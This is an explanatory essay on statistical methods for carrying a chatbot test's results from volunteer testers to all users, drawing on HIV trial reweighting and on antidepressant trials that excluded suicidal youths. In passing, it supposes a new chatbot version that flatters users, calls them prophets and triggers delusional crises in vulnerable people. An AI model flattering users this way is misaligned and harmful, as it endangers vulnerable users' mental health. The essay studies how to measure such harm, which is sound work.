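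A volunteer cohort may similarly be better at comparing two versions of a chatbot than at measuring how common a problem is. If testers are 10% less likely than other users to show signs of dependence on either version, most of that error will cancel out in the comparison. The error will not cancel out if the new version harms mainly people who are missing from the cohort, which is also a problem for experiments.

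Yang and colleagues also improved the survey's estimate of how many people were reluctant to be vaccinated, for which no official count exists. They used the Axios–Ipsos poll to work out how reluctance was related to vaccination, and combined this with the official vaccination figures. The effective size rose from 13 to about 7,900. This overstates the improvement, because their benchmark for reluctance also came from a model based on the Axios–Ipsos poll. But the approach could still be useful to a company that can't measure dependence in all its users. The company could measure something closely related for every user, such as hours of use late at night, and learn from a small random sample how that is related to dependence.

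### Which traits an AI company would need

Weighting works to the extent that researchers have measured, in both the sample and the target population, the traits that affect both who takes part and the outcome. UK Biobank and the census both recorded health, education and housing, which explained much of the difference between people who joined and those who didn't. The Facebook survey lacked data on whatever traits linked answering surveys to getting vaccinated.

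A sample can match the population on many ordinary demographic traits and still be biased. Yang and colleagues examined a telephone poll in India by CVoter, which surveyed about 2,700 people a week. The poll was weighted by age, gender, education, income, social group and rural residence, and the weighted sample closely matched the census on the traits the researchers checked. It still overestimated the vaccination rate by an average of 14 percentage points. The much larger Facebook survey in India had an average error of 37 points.

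Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, argues that researchers should worry less about whether a sample looks like the population in general and more about whether they have measured the traits that change the result. He also notes that data from digital services often contain little good information about users beyond basic demographics. A chatbot company would have more than most outside researchers, but mainly about what people do and less about how they are:

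| Trait | How the company could measure it in testers | How it could measure it in all users |
|---|---|---|
| Country, language, device, free or paid plan | Account records | Account records |
| How often, how long and how late people chat | Usage logs | Usage logs |
| Age | Application form | Stated age, or an estimate |
| Use for emotional support | Software that sorts conversations by topic | The same software, with the same errors |
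| Gender, education, work | Application form | A survey of users |
| Loneliness, past diagnoses, proneness to delusion | Confidential questionnaire | A survey of users, which many would not answer |
| Having someone nearby who would notice a crisis | Confidential questionnaire | The same survey |
| A first illness that has not yet begun | Not possible | Not possible |

The company's usage records could help correct for differences between volunteers and other users. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* describes a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose health system holds records on patients who joined and patients who didn't. Health care use, social circumstances, recorded symptoms and gaps in the records, such as missing smoking status, all helped to distinguish the two groups. Weighting for these differences reduced the effective sample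 size but helped the researchers reproduce more of the genetic associations from earlier studies.

A company could similarly check whether people who chat for hours at night, or who decline to give their age, are less likely to become testers. It should use records from before the test begins. If a new model causes people to chat late into the night, and the company weights testers by how late they chat during the test, the weighting could partly remove the effect the company is looking for.

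But usage logs are too ambiguous to replace questions about mental health. To measure the traits in the lower half of the table, the company would need to ask testers and a random sample of users the same questions. National surveys could supply rough figures, but they describe the public, which may differ from chatbot users. Van Alten and colleagues recommend planning for this before recruitment, so that both groups get identically worded questions. They also suggest paying people to take part and making extra effort to reach those least likely to respond. The company would need to do both in its survey of users, or the survey would have the same bias as the test.

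Weighting cannot add people to the cohort, even if the company knows exactly who is missing. If 10,000 testers had the same shortfall of people with psychotic disorders as the Danish survey, they would include 26 such people instead of 74. The company could correct the proportions by giving each of the 26 a weight of nearly 3. The effective size of the whole cohort would still be about 9,900, but everything the company learned about users with psychosis would come from 26 people.

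## Carrying an experiment's result to a different population: an HIV drug trial

Van Alten and colleagues used weights to correct estimates of the public's health based on UK Biobank's volunteers. A company testing a new chatbot needs an experiment to learn what the new version does to people, and it can weight an experiment's results too. Transportability is the question of whether, and by what formula, an effect measured in one population can be used to compute the effect in another. Statisticians have worked on this question with HIV drug trials. In a much-cited example, Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart reweighted a trial called ACTG 320 in 2010.

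### ACTG 320 before and after weighting

The ACTG 320 trial enrolled 1,156 adults with HIV in the United States between January 1996 and January 1997. All took two older drugs, and a randomly chosen half also took indinavir, from a then-new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. According to Treatment Action Group's *It's time to change the standard of care for people with AIDS*, 63 of the 579 people on the older drugs alone developed AIDS or died, compared with 33 of the 577 who also took indinavir. The board monitoring the trial recommended stopping it early.

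Cole and Stuart measured the effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of AIDS or death among people on the new treatment divided by the rate among people on the old one. The ratio in the trial was 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.77, so indinavir roughly halved the rate.

Cole and Stuart wanted the effect in a broader target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) describes this population as people diagnosed with HIV in the United States in 2006. The CDC had estimated how many of these people were of each sex, race and age group. Cole and Stuart built a dataset with the same proportions and used it to give each participant an inverse probability weight based on those three traits, much as van Alten and colleagues later did with the census.

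After weighting, the hazard ratio was 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.00. The drug still appeared to work, but a little less well, and the interval now reached 1, the value that would mean no effect. A trial with three-fifths as many participants would be expected to give an interval roughly that wide. The trial had recorded only 96 cases of AIDS or death, and weighting made the result depend more heavily on some of them.

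Traits other than age, sex and race probably mattered too. The trial admitted only people with a CD4 count of 200 or less. CD4 cells are the immune cells that HIV destroys, so a low count means advanced disease. Many people have a higher count when they are diagnosed. The trial included nobody like them, and weighting participants by age, sex and race could not make up for their absence. Cole and Stuart said their result held only if they had measured and correctly modelled the traits that affected both selection into the trial and response to the drug.

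In *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs*, Li, Buchanan and Cole (2021) returned to ACTG 320 with better data on the target population, taken from more than 27,000 American patients whose clinics had recorded their CD4 counts. They kept only patients with counts below 200 who had never had modern combination treatment, which made the comparison fairer. But they set the size of the target population at 1.1 million, the number of all Americans living with HIV, most of whom would not have met those conditions. Trials often leave out much of the population that doctors treat. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites an estimate that HIV trials would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the women in one large American study of HIV.

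Weighting can also change the direction of a result. In *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention*, Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues reweighted a trial in Zambia and South Africa that had assigned whole communities to different prevention programmes. In the trial, the risk of catching HIV was 0.10 percentage points higher in communities with universal testing and treatment than in those with standard care. After weighting, it was 0.34 points lower. The weighted figure makes more sense, but its confidence interval runs from −2.04 to 0.96, so the true effect could be in either direction.

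### The transport formula

To carry an effect from a study to a target population, a researcher divides people into types, or strata, by the traits that change the effect. The researcher then measures the effect within each stratum of the study and averages these effects using the target population's proportions:

effect in target population = Σ (effect in stratum v of the study × share of the target population in stratum v)

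The symbol Σ means the sum over all the strata. Another way to do the same calculation is to weight the participants and then compare the two treatment groups. A third way is to fit a model of how the outcome depends on treatment and traits, use it to predict the outcome under each treatment for every member of the target population, and average the differences. Li, Buchanan and Cole also combined weighting with outcome prediction in a doubly robust estimate, which is right if either the model of who joins or the model of outcomes is correct. This guards against a badly fitted model, but it can't make up for a trait that nobody measured.

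Nguyen and colleagues list what has to be true for the formula to work. Applied to a chatbot test, their conditions are:

- The experiment gives a fair answer for its own participants. Random assignment does most of the work here, though people who drop out can still spoil the comparison.
- The treatment is the same in the test and in the world. OpenAI changed HH's system prompt within days of releasing it, so users were then talking to something different from the version that the company had tested.
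- There is overlap, so every type of person in the target population also appears in the cohort.
- People of the same type respond alike, on average, whether or not they joined.
- The company measures traits the same way in testers and in users, and without error.

A company can check overlap for traits it has measured in both groups. It can't use the test's own data to check whether testers respond like other people of their type, because it never sees how those other people respond. Testers can still meet this requirement if they have fewer crises than similar users on either version, as long as the new version adds the same number for both groups.

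Measuring traits the same way in both populations can be difficult. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, carried the results of a chemotherapy trial from 2002–2010 to women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2018–2022. An important trait, whether a tumour had high levels of a protein called HER2, was unknown for 53% of the trial's patients but 10% of the later ones, because doctors tested for it less often in the early 2000s. The researchers had to combine "unknown" and "negative" into one category. A company would have a similar problem if it gave testers a careful questionnaire about delusions but had to guess at other users' delusions from their chat logs.

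The formula also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, give the example of a job training scheme, which may raise the incomes of a few hundred trainees but would help less if everybody received it. Harm from chatbots could instead grow with the number of users, because people who come to share a delusion can find one another online only after the model has reached enough of them.

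### Which traits to measure

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed selection diagrams to help researchers decide which traits to stratify by. The researcher starts with an ordinary causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For a chatbot, arrows would run from the model version, proneness to delusion, and living alone to "crisis". The researcher then adds a marker, usually the letter S, pointing to anything that differs between the study and the target population, either in how common it is or in how it works.

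A marker shows where the populations differ, and any path from it to the outcome could make the study's result wrong for the target population. If testers are less prone to delusion than other users, a marker points to proneness, and the company can block the path by measuring proneness and using it in the formula. The same method works if testers live alone less often. But if testers have fewer crises for an unidentified reason, the marker points directly to "crisis", and the company has nothing in between to measure.

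Researchers who leave a marker off a variable in the diagram are in effect claiming that the variable is the same in both populations, and other people can dispute that claim. But the diagram doesn't show how much each trait matters. Webster-Clark and colleagues point out that blocking every path can mean adjusting for traits that don't change the effect, which makes the estimate less precise for no benefit.

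Whether a trait changes the effect can depend on how one expresses the effect. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* that two populations may have the same risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) but different risk differences, or the reverse. The formula above works for risk differences. For risk ratios, it must instead weight each stratum by its share of the cases that would occur without treatment.

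### Inverse probability or inverse odds

The right weights depend on whether the study's participants belong to the target population. Webster-Clark and colleagues illustrate this with an American trial of aspirin in male doctors. In their 1988 report, the trial's researchers asked whether the results would apply to doctors who had been unwilling or ineligible to take part, and to men who weren't doctors. The men who weren't doctors are a separate population because, unlike some of the doctors outside the trial, they could never have joined it.

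If the target population includes the participants, the right weight is the usual inverse probability weight, 1/p, where p is a participant's chance of joining. If it consists only of other people, the right weight is the inverse of the odds of joining, (1 − p)/p. A participant with a one in five chance of joining then gets a weight of 4 instead of 5, because they represent only similar people who did not join.

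For a company with 2,000 testers and a billion users, the two kinds of weight would average 500,000 and 499,999, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters more when a large share of the population joins, or when the company wants to know about people who couldn't have joined, such as users in a country where it didn't offer the test. Those users had no real chance of joining for the company to estimate. Instead, it combines their records with the testers' records and estimates how likely each kind of record is to come from the test. It then weights the testers by the inverse odds so that they resemble the other group. Every type of user in that group must still appear among the testers, but the testers can also include types that the other country lacks.

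### An example with 2,000 testers

Suppose a company randomly assigns 2,000 volunteers to an old or a new version of its chatbot and counts how many of them have a harmful episode, such as a delusional crisis, during the test. In this invented example, some people have a trait that makes them much more vulnerable:

| | Share of users | Share of testers | Episodes, old version | Episodes, new version | Increase, in points |
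|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 5% | 1% | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| Without it | 95% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 |

The average increase among testers is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.139 percentage points. Among users it would be 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.295 points, more than twice as large. With a billion users, the uncorrected test would predict 1.39 million extra people harmed, but the true figure would be 2.95 million.

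If the company knows who has the trait, it can correct this by weighting the testers. Each tester with the trait gets a weight of 5, because the trait is five times as common among users as among testers, and everyone else gets a weight of 0.96. The weighted average increase is 0.295 points, the correct figure for users.

The effective sample size is still about 1,720, but about two-thirds of the corrected effect comes from the 20 testers with the trait, 10 on each version. The 0.295 is the average the company would get if it repeated the test many times. In any one test, it should expect about one episode among the 10 people with the trait who use the new version. A second episode would raise the estimated increase for people with the trait by 10 points and the estimate for all users by 0.5 points, which is more than the whole effect.

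There is also about a one in four chance that at least 13 of the 20 people would get the same version. If 13 got the new version and 7 got the old, then after the same weighting, people with the trait would make up 6.4% of the new version's users and 3.5% of the old version's. The new version would then look worse partly because a larger share of its users were vulnerable. Webster-Clark and colleagues avoided this problem in their cancer study by weighting each treatment group separately to match the target population. A chatbot company could do the same, or assign equal numbers of people with the trait to each version from the start.

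### How the correction fails

The calculation worked because the company had measured the trait, and because the testers who had it were typical of all users who had it. Without those advantages, the results are quite different:

| What happens | Increase among testers | After weighting | True increase among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company measures the trait, and typical people with it join | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
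| Nobody measures the trait | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.295 |
| Nobody with the trait joins | 0.100 | No valid estimate | 0.295 |
| Only mild cases join | 0.109 | 0.145 | 0.295 |

If nobody measures the trait, the company might try using a related measure, such as late-night use, instead. Suppose 60% of people with the trait chat late at night, compared with 10% of everyone else. Despite this strong association, most late-night users would not have the trait, because people without it are so much more common. Weighting the testers to match users on late-night chatting would raise the share with the trait only from 1% to 1.1%, and the estimated increase from 0.139 to 0.143 points. A useful substitute would have to identify vulnerable people much more precisely.

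A company in this position might do better with the risk ratio. Episodes were 1.54 times as common among testers on the new version as among testers on the old one, close to the ratio of 1.60 for all users. If the company could count episodes among ordinary users of the old version, it would find a rate of 0.49%. Multiplying this by 1.54 gives an increase of about 0.26 points, which is most of the true increase, and the company wouldn't need to measure the trait. But this works only because the invented ratios are similar in people with and without the trait, at 1.67 and 1.5. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that when a treatment causes harm, the ratio of the proportions who stay unharmed with and without it is often more stable across groups. When harm is rare, assuming that this ratio is constant is almost the same as assuming equal risk differences, and multiplying by the testers' risk ratio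 would then give the wrong answer.

If nobody with the trait joins, the test shows an increase of 0.1 points among everyone else but doesn't measure the effect on the remaining 5% of users. In principle, the new version could cause an episode in all of those people or prevent one in all of them, so the average change across all users could be anywhere from about −4.9 to 5.1 points. The company can narrow this range only with evidence from outside the test. The makers of antidepressants faced this problem after they excluded suicidal patients from their trials.

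The hardest case to notice is when only mildly affected people with the trait join. Suppose the new version raises these testers' risk by 1 point, while the average increase for all users with the trait is still 4 points. The company has measured the trait, and 20 people with it have joined. After weighting, the cohort has exactly the right share of people with the trait, and the effective size is again about 1,720. Weighting moves the estimate from 0.109 to 0.145, which is closer to the true figure but still less than half of it.

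This may well be the most realistic of the failures. In the Danish survey that Rygner and colleagues studied, mentally ill people who took part were far less likely to die over the next five years than those who did not. If a company asked testers only whether they had ever had a psychiatric diagnosis, it would put both groups in one stratum. Asking about severity as well would show that severe cases were missing, but the company would still not know how the new version affected them.

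*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of principles endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, describes how researchers assess feasibility before they calculate anything. They check whether a study has measured the traits that matter and whether the two populations overlap on them. The time to do this is before recruitment, as with van Alten and colleagues' advice on matching questions.

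### When being a tester changes the result

Even a cohort that matched the population could give the wrong answer, because taking part in a test can affect people. Trials of efavirenz, another HIV drug, linked it to more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while studies of patients in ordinary care found no such increase. *Transportability from Randomized Trials to Clinical Care* (2021) used inverse odds weights to examine whether differences between the trial patients and those in ordinary care could explain the disagreement. The setting may also matter, for example if trial staff ask about suicidal thoughts more often than staff in a busy clinic do.

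Engagement effects are effects of taking part in a trial that don't come from the treatment itself. Dahabreh and colleagues imagine a trial comparing two kinds of weight-loss surgery, in which participants also attend regular clinic visits and get advice on diet and exercise. The advice might help them lose weight whichever operation they had. The invitation alone could also have an effect if it reminded people of the dangers of obesity. In one real experiment, researchers randomly chose which people to ask for informed consent and then gave everyone a placebo. The people they hadn't asked reported better sleep than those they had.

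Testers know the chatbot is unfinished and that the company wants to hear about its faults. Because they have just agreed to look for problems, they may be slower to believe a chatbot that calls them a prophet. They may also report a frightening conversation early enough for staff to help.

Whether this spoils the comparison depends on how much it changes the outcome under each version. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh, 2024) shows that the usual formula still gives the right average effect if taking part changes the outcome by the same amount under both treatments. In the invented example, people with the trait have episodes 6% of the time with the old version and 10% with the new one. If being a tester lowers both figures by 2 percentage points, to 4% and 8%, the increase is still 4 points. If it halves them, to 3% and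 5%, the increase falls to 2 points but the ratio stays the same. The company could then multiply that ratio by the 6% rate among ordinary users with the trait to get the correct 10%, provided it could identify those users.

With flattery, neither is very likely. Being alert to faults should protect people mainly from the version that has the fault. Suppose testers with the trait still have episodes 6% of the time with the old version, but only 7% with the new, more flattering one. The company would measure an increase of 1 point instead of 4, and its weighted estimate for all users would be 0.145 points. It would get the same estimate if only mild cases had joined, so it couldn't tell which problem it had. The two problems need different remedies, because recruiting more severe cases would not make testers behave like people who don't know they are in a test.

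An ordinary A/B test largely avoids engagement effects, because users don't volunteer and may not know which version they have. A company could run one alongside the volunteer test and compare the change in something it can measure in both, such as hours spent talking to the model. If the new version affected volunteers and similar ordinary users differently, the company would have reason to distrust the volunteers' other results. But the A/B test exposes people to the new version without their agreement, which is harder to defend when the company already suspects that version is dangerous.

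Dahabreh and colleagues also recommend treating invitation and participation as separate steps, and collecting data on both people who weren't invited and people who declined. A chatbot company has usage records for all of them. If it invited people at random, it could measure whether the invitation itself changed how people used the chatbot.

### Sensitivity analysis

When a company can't measure a trait in the whole population, it can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much its answer would change under different assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues developed a version for traits recorded in a trial but not in the target population. They illustrated it with ACTG 320 and Cole and Stuart's target population, using synthetic trial records because the real ones weren't openly available.

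A chatbot company would often be in this position, because it can give testers a confidential questionnaire but can't make a billion users complete one. In the invented example, the increase is 0.1 points in people without the trait and 3.9 points more in people with it, so

increase among users = 0.1 + 3.9 × share of users with the trait

The company chooses a plausible range for the share, perhaps from national surveys, and calculates the increase at each end. If between 1% and 10% of users have the trait, the increase is between 0.139 and 0.49 points. The company can also start from the largest increase it would accept without delaying a launch. If that is 0.2 points, it needs to know only whether more than about 2.6% of users have the trait, which may be much easier to determine than the exact share.

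The 3.9 is also an estimate, based on 20 people in this example. Nguyen and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval at each end of the range and report the outer limits. They also advise researchers to assume that a trait changes the effect if they are unsure, because trials are usually too small to rule it out. In their simulations, first weighting the participants on the other traits reduced bias, but it made the estimates more variable and the margins of error somewhat too narrow.

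If nobody has measured the trait, even in testers, the company has to assume more. The error in its estimate is the difference between users and testers in how common the trait is, multiplied by the difference in effect between people with and without the trait. In the example, that is 0.04 × 3.9 = 0.156 points. The company would have to guess both numbers, but it could still ask experts whether a combination large enough to change its decision is plausible.

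The same approach can show how much it would matter if severe cases were missing. If the company thinks the true increase for people with the trait could be anywhere from the 1 point it measured to 8 points, the increase for all users is between 0.145 and 0.495 points. The upper figure comes entirely from the company's assumption about people it never tested. A company that wants to launch has an incentive to assume a smaller increase, so it would be better for clinicians to set the range before anyone sees the results.

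## Antidepressant trials that left out suicidal patients

If no vulnerable people join a test, weighting the results can't show what the product does to them. Researchers who tested antidepressants on children and teenagers usually excluded patients at high risk of suicide, for safety reasons. Regulators later had to use the same trials to decide whether the drugs made young people suicidal.

The trials revealed a harm even though they excluded many of the patients most at risk. But the harm became clear only when regulators combined results from many trials, and researchers still disagree about what it means for the excluded patients.

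### A signal that needed 24 trials

In 2003, British and American regulators became concerned about paroxetine, one of the antidepressants called SSRIs. Trial data, much of it unpublished, suggested that young people taking it had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, explain that the trials had classified such events differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore asked suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify all the reports by one scheme, without knowing who had taken the drug and who had taken a placebo.

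The FDA pooled 24 antidepressant trials, for depression and other conditions such as anxiety, with about 4,400 young patients. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* (Antonuccio and Healy, 2012) reports that suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on a placebo. Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality Children and Adolescents* gives the risk ratio as 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). In the depression trials alone, it was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68). No participant died by suicide.

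The Institute of Medicine's workshop summary *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010) reports that only one of the 24 trials found a statistically significant difference by itself. The average trial had about 180 patients, so at the pooled rates about four patients on the drug and two on the placebo would have had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also designed the trials to test whether the drugs relieved depression and other disorders, not to measure suicide risk.

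*Antidepressants and Suicide Risk: How Did Specific Information in FDA Safety Warnings Affect Treatment Patterns?* reports that the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 in September 2004 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The FDA ordered the warning the following month and later pooled 372 trials with 99,231 adults. Three scientists, two of whom had worked on that analysis, summarise the results in a summer 2026 article in the policy magazine *Regulation*. Among adults under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on an antidepressant as on a placebo. The drugs made no overall difference to suicidal thoughts and behaviour between ages 25 and 64, and had a protective effect from 65.

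### How participants differed from other young people

Late in 2004, a reporter asked Joel Greenhouse, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, to review the FDA's analysis of young patients. This request drew him into the subject, according to Kauffman's short profile for the university. Greenhouse, Kaizar and colleagues (2008), in *Generalizing from clinical trial data*, then examined whether the trial participants resembled young people in the community. They compared the participants' demographic and clinical characteristics, including rates of suicidal thoughts and behaviour, with those in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a nationally representative US government survey of school students.

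Suicidal thoughts and behaviour were significantly more common in the survey than among the adolescents in the trials, as one would expect if the entry rules had kept out those most at risk. The method is useful because researchers need only a survey of the target population that covers some of the same traits, not records of the people a trial turned away.

However, the size of such a gap is hard to interpret. Students in the survey were asked about the previous 12 months, whereas most trials last a few weeks and may count only what patients mention to staff. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk: A Comprehensive Overview* (2010) suggests that suicidal acts may be about as frequent in trials as among ordinary patients, once both are converted to yearly rates. But if most crises come soon after treatment starts, the conversion exaggerates the trials' rates, because multiplying the total from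 an eight-week trial by six or seven gives too many for a year.

Other evidence suggests that the trials missed many of the patients doctors treat. *Generalizability of Clinical Trial Results for Adolescent Major Depressive Disorder* (2017) applied typical entry rules to 592 adolescents with major depression from a national sample. The rules would have excluded 61.9% of them from a drug trial, for all reasons combined, and 42.2% from a psychotherapy trial. Brent, Gibbons and colleagues note in *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* (2018) that almost all drug trials for young people with depression exclude anyone who has recently attempted suicide. Yet in one large American health system, a suicide attempt was a common reason for starting an antidepressant.

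### How exclusion can reverse a result

In 2009, the statisticians Weisberg, Hayden and Pontes argued that a trial with unusually healthy participants could make a drug that protects patients overall look dangerous. According to the Institute of Medicine, they used statistical models to show that stricter entry rules give a trial more potential to exaggerate relative risk. They warned that such cautious rules might harm "exactly those people whom the study is designed to help".

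A drug can prevent a suicidal crisis only in someone who would otherwise have one. When researchers turn away high-risk patients, they exclude most of the people the drug could protect, but those who remain can still react badly to it.

In an invented example, 20% of young people with depression are at high risk, and 30% of these have a suicidal crisis if they take a placebo. Among the other 80%, the figure is 2% on a placebo and 4% on the drug. Researchers admit only low-risk patients, so they find that the drug doubles the risk. The effect across all patients depends on what it does to the people they didn't test:

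| Crises among high-risk patients, placebo → drug | Result of the trial | All patients, placebo | All patients, drug | True risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 15% | 2% → 4% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 0.82 |
| 30% → 30% | 2% → 4% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 1.21 |
| 30% → 45% | 2% → 4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 1.61 |

The trial result is the same in each case. If the drug halves the risk for high-risk patients, it prevents 14 crises per 1,000 patients overall, and a warning that discouraged its use would do harm. If it raises their risk to 45%, it causes 46 extra crises per 1,000, more than twice the 20 estimated from the trial. The risk ratio is still lower than in the trial, because high-risk patients also have so many crises on the placebo.

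Admitting a few high-risk patients helps only if researchers know who they are. If 2% of participants were at high risk and the drug halved their risk, the trial would still show a ratio of about 1.65. Weighting could correct this, but John Mann and colleagues, whose work Psychiatric Times describes, pointed out that the real trials hadn't documented past suicide attempts. They recommended enrolling high-risk patients and stratifying by risk.

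It is much less certain whether antidepressants protect the patients the trials excluded. At the Institute of Medicine's workshop, the statistician Robert Gibbons said that in trials of epilepsy drugs in people with bipolar disorder, the placebo group had a lower suicide rate than untreated patients in the general population. This supports the claim that trials select healthier people, but it doesn't show that the drugs would have helped the patients they exclude.

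Studies of ordinary patients might fill the gap, but their results conflict. One study of insurance claims compared 10,500 people who had attempted suicide with nearly 42,000 who hadn't and, after adjusting for the severity of depression, found that antidepressants were protective. Another, similar study found more suicidal behaviour in young people on antidepressants but not in adults, much as the FDA did. Doctors tend to give drugs to sicker patients, and neither study could fully adjust for that.

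The age pattern also suggests that excluding suicidal patients doesn't fully explain the raised risk. *Suicidality, Depression, and the FDA* (Iltis et al., 2020) documents that the trials behind FDA approval of antidepressants excluded suicidal people. If exclusion alone could make a harmless drug look dangerous, the pooled adult trials should have shown a raised risk at every age, but they showed it only in young adults. Exclusion may still have exaggerated the risk for young people, but something about being young probably matters too.

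### What patients mention and what staff ask

Most of the trials relied on spontaneous reports, meaning staff recorded suicidal thoughts or behaviour if a patient mentioned them. TORDIA, a later American trial, shows how much this can miss. Its researchers gave new treatments to 334 teenagers whose depression had not improved on an SSRI. Psychiatric News reports that staff relied on spontaneous reports for the first 181 participants, then questioned the other 153 every week using a standard scale.

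| | Spontaneous reports | Weekly questions |
|---|---|---|
| New or worse suicidal thoughts, a threat or an attempt | 8.8% | 20.8% |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | 2.2% | 17.6% |

Brent and colleagues later described the first difference as an undercount by a factor of 2.5, slightly more than these percentages give. Staff also learned of suicidal behaviour sooner when they asked, after two weeks instead of five, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers switched methods partway through instead of assigning participants at random, so the later group may have been somewhat more troubled, but that would not easily explain an eightfold difference in self-injury. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many serious events they found, such as those that put someone in hospital.

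An undercount doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between two treatments. If staff learn of 40% of crises in both groups, the risk ratio stays the same, although the smaller numbers make it less precise. But the ratio is distorted if one group reports more readily. Patients with side effects, for example, may talk to staff more often and so have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Suppose 5% of each group has such thoughts, and staff learn of 80% of cases on the drug but 40% on the placebo. They would record rates of 4% and 2%, the FDA's figures, even though the drug had no effect on suicidal thoughts.

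Asking everyone the same questions should prevent this. Brent and colleagues cite a placebo-controlled trial that did so and found no difference in suicidal events between two antidepressants and the placebo. But poor questions can miss events that written reports reveal. In the paroxetine trials, blinded reviewers of the written reports found suicidal events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on the placebo, while the suicide items on the depression questionnaires showed no difference. Spielmans and colleagues conclude that such items can't reliably detect suicidal events. They also describe a study of recorded interviews from adult trials, in which interviewers asked too few follow-up questions 81% of the time.

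Researchers must also decide which treatment to attribute each suicidal event to. TADS, the only trial with a statistically significant result on its own, found suicidal events in 10 of 109 teenagers on the SSRI fluoxetine and 3 of 112 on a placebo during its first 12 weeks. A later paper covering 36 weeks reported 16 and 12, and the difference was no longer significant. Spielmans and colleagues report that nine of the 12 in the placebo group were taking an SSRI at the time. Four had left the trial and started medication elsewhere, and five had switched after the placebo phase ended. Counting people by their original group is standard practice because it preserves the random assignment, but here it hid most of the difference between drug and placebo.

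A chatbot company faces the same choices. Comments and thumbs-down clicks are spontaneous reports, but the company could instead ask every tester the same questions each week. The reporting bias might run the other way, because testers who enjoy a flattering version may complain less. Testers may also go back to the old version or use a rival chatbot partway through, so the company should record what they were using when something went wrong.

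### Entry rules since the warning

More than twenty years after the warning, many researchers still keep suicidal young people out of trials. Hudson, Read-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How the risk of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury is assessed*, reviewed 89 trials of treatments for depression in people aged 18 or under. Most tested psychological treatments. In 49 trials (55%), researchers excluded people because of their risk of suicide or self-harm. The other 40 did not mention such a rule, though they may still have had one.

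The most common reason for exclusion was active suicidal thinking, for example with a plan. Of the 49 trials, 26 did not record how many people they had excluded for risk. Among those that did, the share excluded ranged from 0% to 37%. A low figure can be misleading because clinicians who know the rules may never refer their most suicidal patients, much as the London clinicians tended to ask healthier patients about research. Only 36 of the 89 trials reported monitoring risk after treatment began.

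Ryan, Kharrazi and colleagues (2022) counted exclusions and refusals separately in 36 American trials that had measured suicide-related outcomes in young people. Researchers excluded 36.4% of potential participants, while 25.5% refused to take part. So even in research about suicide, entry rules can keep out at least as many people as refuse to join.

Researchers exclude suicidal people mostly because of concerns about safety and liability, according to *Implementing a suicide risk management protocol as part of a multisite clinical trial* (2025). These concerns are serious, especially when a participant might get only a placebo. Iltis and colleagues argue that researchers also have an ethical duty to produce results that apply to the people who will use the treatment. When a trial excludes the most vulnerable patients for safety, doctors have to treat those patients without good evidence.

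TORDIA shows that trials can include suicidal patients. Nearly 60% of its participants had suicidal thoughts when they joined. Everyone got an active treatment, either another SSRI or the antidepressant venlafaxine, with or without psychotherapy. Overall, suicidal events and self-injury did not differ significantly between the treatments. But NIMH's *Suicidal Thinking May Be Predicted Among Certain Teens with Depression* reports that among teenagers with more severe suicidal thinking at the start, those on venlafaxine injured themselves more often. A trial with the usual entry rules would have excluded many of these teenagers and could easily have missed the difference. TORDIA had no placebo group, however, so it could not show whether either drug was safer than no drug.

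### The dispute over the warning

Critics of the boxed warning say it discouraged doctors from treating depressed young people and so led to more suicides. Suicides among young Americans rose by 18% in 2004, after about 15 years of decline, while antidepressant prescriptions for children fell. Kauffman reports that Greenhouse and his collaborators found the number was still above the earlier trend in 2005. MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality* describes a later study in *Health Affairs* that also linked the warnings to more suicidal behaviour. Brent and colleagues say that about 11 times as many young people respond to an antidepressant as develop suicidal thoughts or behaviour on one. In spring 2026, Khan, Arora and Prasad called on the FDA to move the warning from the box to an ordinary section of the label.

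The warning's defenders have a strong reply about timing. Spielmans and colleagues point out that the FDA ordered the warning in October 2004, too late to explain most of that year's rise. The summer 2026 reply in *Regulation* reports that prescribing to young people fell 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007. Over the same period, suicide rates fell 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and 30% among girls aged 15 to 19, with smaller falls among boys. The steep rise among girls began around 2013, after prescribing had recovered. The defenders also argue that without a prominent warning, a doctor might mistake a bad reaction for worsening depression and raise the dose.

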